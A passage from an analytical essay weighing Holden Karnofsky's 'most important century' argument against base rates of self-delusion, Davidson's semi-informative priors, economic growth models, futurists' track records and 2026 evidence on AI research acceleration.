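Another commenter, ofer, thought everyone was estimating the wrong thing, and that what matters is whether people should act as if they live at the hinge. Suppose Alice finds herself elected president of a country with an enormous number of citizens, and reasons that she is much more likely to be a deluded citizen than the real president. The citizens would still want everyone in her position to do the job rather than try to regain their grip on reality, because the country needs a functioning president, and it makes no difference to them if some deluded people also act as if they were president.

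This argument works well against the worry about simulations, which ofer had in mind. If our actions matter much less in a dream or simulation, we lose little by assuming that we are not in one. The argument works less well against ordinary mistakes. Deluded presidents do no harm in the example, but people who wrongly think they live at the hinge of history may spend money that MacAskill would have had them invest, or stop working on real problems. With a 15% chance of being right, acting on the belief is worthwhile only if the gain from being right is more than about 5.6 times the loss from being wrong. That seems likely if the future of the galaxy is at stake. With a 0.002% chance, the gain has to be about 56,000 times the loss. It may well be, but then the decision rests almost entirely on an estimate of the stakes that nobody can check.

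### People who were wrong

The value of b above is made up. To replace it with a real one, somebody would have to study people who thought their own time or cause uniquely important and count how many were mistaken.

In the burden-of-proof post, Karnofsky considers one such group, the many people now and throughout history who have claimed that their work was hugely important, often with global or even galactic stakes. He writes that most of them have to be wrong. They don't strictly have to be, because many causes can be hugely important at once, and only claims to be the *most* important exclude one another. But it is hard to believe that most of them were right. It is easier to check the claims of startup founders, another of his examples. There may be millions of startups, and hardly any become the next Google, even when their founders expect it.

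Millenarian movements, whose members expect a sudden and total transformation of the world, are a closer match. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date derived from the Book of Daniel. Like Karnofsky, they thought that history as people had known it would soon end and that those then alive were in a special position. They relied on scripture, while he relies on trends and surveys that a critic can look up, which is a reason to give him a lower e. On the other hand, the Millerites found out that they were wrong the next morning, and a forecast that spreads its probability over the years to 2100 can't be checked that quickly.

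Estimating b from millenarians alone would be a mistake, because people tend to use the word for movements whose prophecies failed. Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy, and soon worried about what governments would do with it. Like the millenarians, he thought he had found something that would change the world, but nobody counts him as one of them. A fair sample would include both him and Miller.

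Karnofsky answers that the important question is whether his claim has better arguments, or more trustworthy people behind it, than other claims of this type. He adds that anyone this deep into the series is in a good position to judge. This is his weakest reply, because the fishiness argument is a reason to doubt that sort of judgement, and people who have read that far are more likely than most to have found the series convincing.

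### Rules that fail when it counts

He also has a more general reply. What bothers him about these objections is that they would apply to almost anything. Presumably somebody, at some time, will live in the most important century, and Karnofsky thinks we should be suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. (A footnote makes an exception for overwhelming evidence, but he doesn't think we can assume it will always be there when needed.)

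A rule can fail those few people and still be right on average. A doctor who tells every patient with a headache that it isn't a brain tumour will be right nearly every time, but wrong about every patient who has one. Suppose there are 1,000 centuries, one of them the most important, with one thinker in each. If all the thinkers refuse to believe that theirs is the most important, one of them is wrong. If they all trust their own reasoning, the invented numbers give about five false alarms, plus a one in ten chance of missing the real case. Anyone who only wants to minimise mistakes should therefore refuse. To defend trusting one's own reasoning, Karnofsky has to say that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which turns his reply into a version of ofer's. The doctor could likewise order more scans without believing that any particular patient has a tumour.

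The reply is more effective against skeptics with less extreme priors. Someone who starts from 1 in 1,000 can change their mind if they decide that mistakes of this kind are rarer than about 1 in 50, which is demanding but imaginable. Someone who starts from 1 in 10 million would have to decide that they are rarer than 1 in 500,000, and no one is that reliable about the long-run future. That person has adopted the kind of rule Karnofsky describes, under which people who do live in the most important century could never find out by thinking about it.

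Karnofsky has also asked others to meet a burden of proof. In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, an archive of his forum posts, he objects to putting the odds of civilizational collapse above 90%. He argued that such a collapse would be unprecedented, and that many past risks did not end in catastrophe even though the people worried about them saw no clear way to deal with them. A critic answered with reasoning from Karnofsky's own series: the next century is bound to be unprecedented, because current growth cannot continue. Karnofsky replied that he had meant that it is very hard to justify more than 90% confidence in anything without a strong base rate, not that unprecedented events start with a low prior. That is consistent with claiming a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important, and it also counts against a skeptic who is 99.99999% sure that it is not.

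### Why so few people agree

When a commenter asked him what he meant by "wild", Karnofsky mentioned a second source of suspicion besides ego and wishful thinking. If we were in such a special position, he would expect more people to remark on it. But he thought we should accept that something very important is getting little attention, and that some people wrongly imagine they can avoid this conclusion by assuming that transformative AI is far off.

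The economist Philip Trammell's blog post "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?", which Becker-Kahn cited against the series, gives a reason to take the lack of agreement more seriously. Trammell considers a long argument made of fuzzy steps, each of them plausible. Most people who try to follow it give up, but at different steps. If there are ten steps and each convinces 80% of the people who reach it, only about 11% will accept the conclusion. Yet those 11% can truthfully tell any skeptic that most people who considered the step she rejects found it convincing. They will feel very secure, because everyone who has been through the whole argument agrees with them and each objection looks like a minority opinion. Trammell concludes that widespread disagreement deserves some weight even when each person's reason for it seems wrong, and that people's failure to engage is also informative.

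How much we learn from people abandoning an argument partway through depends on why they abandon it. If each of ten steps convinces 80% of people because it is about 80% likely to be true, and the steps are independent, then the conclusion has an 11% chance of being true and the crowd as a whole is right to doubt it. If a fifth of them leave at each step because it sounds like science fiction, their leaving is little evidence about whether the step is true. Karnofsky also estimates the date of transformative AI in several independent ways, so that part of his case is not a chain, and a reader can reject one estimate and keep the rest. The steps from AI to the end of human control to a stable galactic civilization do form a chain, and he correctly multiplies their probabilities.

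In *AI Timelines*, a later post in the series, Karnofsky wrote that, as of 2021, no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims, because no field existed to study them. AI researchers gave survey answers close to his own figures, but he saw signs that they had not thought hard about the question. He compared relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

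Open Philanthropy had therefore commissioned reports on the main parts of the argument and sent several of them to outside reviewers. Economists reviewed the report on growth, machine learning researchers the one on the cost of training a brain-sized AI model, and specialists in probability the one on priors. Karnofsky says some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but never because a report contradicted a clear consensus. This is more review than most blog series get, but it doesn't fully answer Trammell. Each group checked only the part it knew about, so an economist could accept that a model of explosive growth is possible without endorsing the most important century hypothesis.

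Karnofsky also describes a skeptic he has a good deal of sympathy for. This person finds the thesis too wild, suspects self-delusion, doesn't trust their own ability to assess the arguments, and worries that the people discussing them are few, alike and insular. They want to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have debated the arguments and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky has felt most of this himself and objects only to the waiting, because a field could take decades to form and transformative AI might arrive first. He compares the situation to a slow-motion COVID-19 with higher stakes.

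He also thinks publicity is the best way to find any fatal flaw, because people with devastating counterarguments may consider the idea too silly to discuss and might speak up if it became more influential. But publicity also attracts supporters, and someone newly convinced that this is the most important century has a much stronger motive to write about it than someone who thinks the idea is silly.

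Karnofsky's last reason goes back to GiveWell, whose critics used to argue that insisting on randomised trials could rule out some of the best opportunities to do good. He thinks they were right. In his view, fear of self-delusion is a good reason to look hard for flaws in the hypothesis and for any bias towards self-importance, but someone who has looked as far as is practical and found nothing except that fear should not dismiss the hypothesis. He is willing to risk fooling himself, along with a small circle of like-minded people, in order to act well when the stakes are highest. This is a sensible policy for a grantmaker who can spread money over many bets, but it is no reason to think the delusion any less likely.

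### The email to Tyler Cowen

In March 2022 Karnofsky made his case in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, a prominent doubter, who published it on the blog Marginal Revolution. Karnofsky told him not to judge the subject by its most intricate debates. Climate scientists' arguments about specifics would also bewilder a newcomer, he wrote, and that is no reason to discount what they broadly believe. He didn't see how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI this century much below one in three. He reckoned that this made it at least half as likely as a nuclear war, and that the average nuclear war was at least ten times less likely to have very long-run effects. He feared that people like Cowen would keep treating transformative AI as a remote possibility until it was obviously upon them.

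One in three is half of Karnofsky's figure, and it concerns only the arrival of transformative AI, against which the fishiness argument is much weaker. If a is 20%, the estimate for 2100 based on little besides past effort, the invented values of e and b give a 97% chance that a believer has reasoned well. Perhaps b should be far higher here, given how often people have been too optimistic about AI, but the chance is still 78% even if half of those who reason badly expect transformative AI this century.

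Karnofsky also told Cowen that specific arguments for a date later than 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent". He mentioned the economist Robin Hanson, whose case for a longer wait he found unconvincing, and who still expected simulated human minds to set off explosive growth this century. If Trammell is right, such arguments would be scarce whether or not the skeptics had a point, because people who find a claim implausible seldom write papers against it. Karnofsky partly allowed for this. He asked Cowen to say more if Cowen's own probability was far below a third, but added that people cannot always fully explain their forecasts. Cowen did not do so in that post, and let Karnofsky have the last word "for now".

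## What the records of AI research, growth and forecasting imply

### Decades of failure

AI researchers have been trying to match human intelligence since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by 2021 they had not succeeded in about 65 years. Karnofsky occasionally heard people cite this as a reason to expect more failure. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the report behind the 20% figure for 2100, Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson calculated how much weight to give this record. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

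Davidson starts from Laplace's law of succession, the rule behind the 1/(n + 2) chance of lock-in or extinction. Laplace's own example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last n days. Davidson replaces the sunrises with years in which nobody built AGI. After 64 such years, the chance of another is 65/66, the chance of one more after that is 66/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is

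65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%.

That leaves roughly a 20% chance that someone builds AGI by then. Starting the forecast a year later, with 65 failures and 15 years to go, lowers the chance to a little over 18%.

Davidson thinks this is too high. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/k. After n years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). If k is 300, the chance after 64 such years is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

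The 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because a run of failures that long is quite normal for a project with a 1 in 300 chance each year. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That may be a reasonable opinion, but the skeptic has to defend it with something other than the record of failure.

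Davidson gets his 1 in 300 from comparisons he calls fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved in a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that never reached their goals. Mathematicians had settled notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He would accept any rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

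A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the method useless. This is a fair complaint about treating each year as a trial. But in Davidson's formula, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 years, so people who can't picture a first trial can still judge whether 299 years seems too long.

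### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people and money went into AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial. Davidson's second version instead counts each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He estimates from published papers that the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% in this version.

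A third version counts every 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. In 2020 that system was OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that spending on the largest training run would reach either $100 million, which he considered conservative, or $100 billion. His central estimate was 15%. The conservative figure was out of date within about two years, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

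Davidson gives each version a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The table compares his results with Karnofsky's 2021 estimates.

| By | Davidson's best guess | Davidson's range | Karnofsky | Bayes factor from the best guess | Bayes factor from the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% | over 10% | 1.3 | 11 |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% | about 50% | 6.7 | 32 |
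| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% | about two thirds | 8 | 38 |

Two successful clinical trials would provide a factor of about 9 by MacAskill's measure. Even a skeptic who starts at the bottom of Davidson's range needs fewer than four such trials. Karnofsky adds that the figures could be somewhat higher for transformative AI than for AGI, because AI might transform the world without being fully general.

However, anyone who starts from Davidson's 20% and then updates on the draft report by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, counts some evidence twice. Cotra's report put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson's third version already includes the growth of computing power, and it draws partly on guesses about how much computation a human brain performs in 30 years and how much evolution performed in producing brains. Several of these inputs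 come from Cotra's report. The overlap is probably not large, since Davidson's estimate for 2036 would be about 5% without the third version, instead of 8%.

### Growth of 3% a year

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks PASTA could mean growth of 100% a year or more. The objection is that the world doesn't change that fast, and that if it were about to, growth would already be speeding up. Growth has instead stagnated in the richest countries. Karnofsky finds this objection reasonable, and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

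He replies that growth looks steady only if you ignore everything before the last couple of centuries. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to many millennia of economic growth. In such models, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. That can't happen, so the model must break down at some point, but it may still be informative about the years before that. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* says that Roodman's model gives a 50% probability of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043. Karnofsky gives a range of 2043 to 2065.

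Roodman warned people to read the projection "loosely". His model can't fully accommodate anything as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. It also leaves out the fact that people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, which could hold growth back for decades unless robots replace workers.

Davidson took up the same question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, fast enough to double the world economy every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if people can turn money into extra AI workers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. That is enough for Karnofsky,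 who uses the growth reports only to argue that economics gives no strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI.

The writer Magnus Vinding thought Karnofsky had overlooked the best evidence against his view. In the comments on the burden-of-proof post, Vinding pointed out that the world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965, had doubled three times since, and was now growing by about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. Humanity may therefore already have passed its peak growth rate.

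His essay *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) also points out that nearly all the actual growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were in the upper part of the range Roodman's model predicted, while those from 1980 to 2019 were all in the lower part and generally sinking. This worsening fit makes the model a poor guide to the next decade. Vinding also noted that most economists expected growth to slow, that scientific ideas were getting harder to find, and that electric motors, already about 90% efficient, could not get many times better. Supercomputers had been falling behind their old trend since about 2013. The computing power used for the largest AI training runs had grown exponentially from 2012 to 2018, but that growth seemed to have stopped.

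Karnofsky accepted much of this. He said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the probability of a growth explosion this century well under 50%, maybe at 5–10%, and that he got above 50% by looking at AI itself. Moving from 5–10% to above 50% takes a Bayes factor of at least 9 to 19, in line with the table above. If growth had not slowed and researchers were still producing insights as easily as before, he would have written a very different series. But he denied that Vinding's trends created a very high burden of proof, and noted that the growth models he relied on already accounted for ideas getting harder to find.

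The equation for research progress in Davidson's report on priors helps to locate the disagreement. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, technology grows at a rate of

δ × L × A^(φ − 1),

where δ is a constant and φ is lower the harder new ideas are to find. Suppose φ is −1. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers then achieve only a quarter of the previous growth rate, so growth slows down unless their number quadruples. The human population will not quadruple each time. The number of AI researchers might, if each doubling of technology allows the world to run at least four times as many of them. Harder ideas therefore don't rule out an explosion, but they do increase the amount of hardware it needs. Vinding suspected that hardware was the real disagreement, and asked Karnofsky why anyone should expect a hardware explosion when progress in chips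 was slowing.

Since then, hardware has turned out to be the weakest part of Vinding's case. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year. This does not refute what he wrote about Moore's law, because buying more chips adds capacity even if the chips improve slowly. Spending on chips also cannot outgrow the economy forever. Vinding has done better on growth itself, since world output is still growing at far less than 30% a year.

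### Earlier hype

AI enthusiasts have also been wrong before. Karnofsky had sometimes heard that transformative AI is always "just around the corner", so he relied on a review of past forecasts that Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had written. Muehlhauser found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme even that period's best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the disappointment. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser could not say whether the critics of the 1960s would have persuaded him at the time, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have.

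If this is right, forecasts of human-level AI were overconfident in one period, not continuously, though that is still a bad start. But these forecasts failed because nobody built AGI in the following decades, and Davidson's prior already accounts for that, so a skeptic who lowers the prior again because of the forecasters is counting the same failure twice. The forecasters' mistakes are a better reason to distrust the arguments Karnofsky uses to get from 20% to two thirds.

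Karnofsky's 2022 post "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine" discusses Arb Research's scoring of old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein did badly, but the other two did well enough for Karnofsky to reject the idea that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu then graded several well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found their records poor. Luu found better records among people with detailed knowledge of the subject they were forecasting. Neither exercise is a close test of Karnofsky, because he gives probabilities, and a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 can't be marked right or wrong by itself.

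### Forecasts and evidence in 2026

Some recent AI forecasts are easier to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of its contributors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

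A panel of experts made the opposite mistake. In April and May 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

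The same panel gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If most members did come to agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 falls between the last two. His two thirds by 2100 is lower than the panel's 80%, although the panel was answering a slightly different question.

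The experts also gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be on the scale of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. Karnofsky's claims about transformative AI don't seem wild compared with these forecasts.

Newer evidence has led some forecasters much further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic, where Karnofsky works, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate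 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.

Cotra worked at METR by then but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

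The AI Futures Project treated METR's assessment as its most important new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

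These forecasts need much stronger evidence than Karnofsky's. Davidson's 8% over 16 years is about 1 in 200 for a single year, so a 35–65% chance of something like AGI by the end of 2027 requires a Bayes factor of roughly 110 to 370. One assessment with such a wide range of estimates can't supply all of that evidence. Most must come from the progress of the last five years, which Davidson's method deliberately ignores. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now makes them too low, because AI can do hours of expert work and speeds up its own development.

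According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, forecasters mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Some of this is a sensible response to news, but these swings are a reason not to put too much weight on opinion in any one month. If METR is right, AI has already made research faster at one company, but AI that replaces the researchers and an economy that grows by 30% a year are still forecasts.

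Karnofsky has not become more cautious. In an interview with Robert Wiblin after joining Anthropic, he talked about helping "maybe humanity's most important event ever go better". The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the first of his three probabilities, that of transformative AI. It is much less relevant to the other two, which are the chance that humans then lose their central place and the chance that whatever replaces them could build a civilization lasting billions of years.
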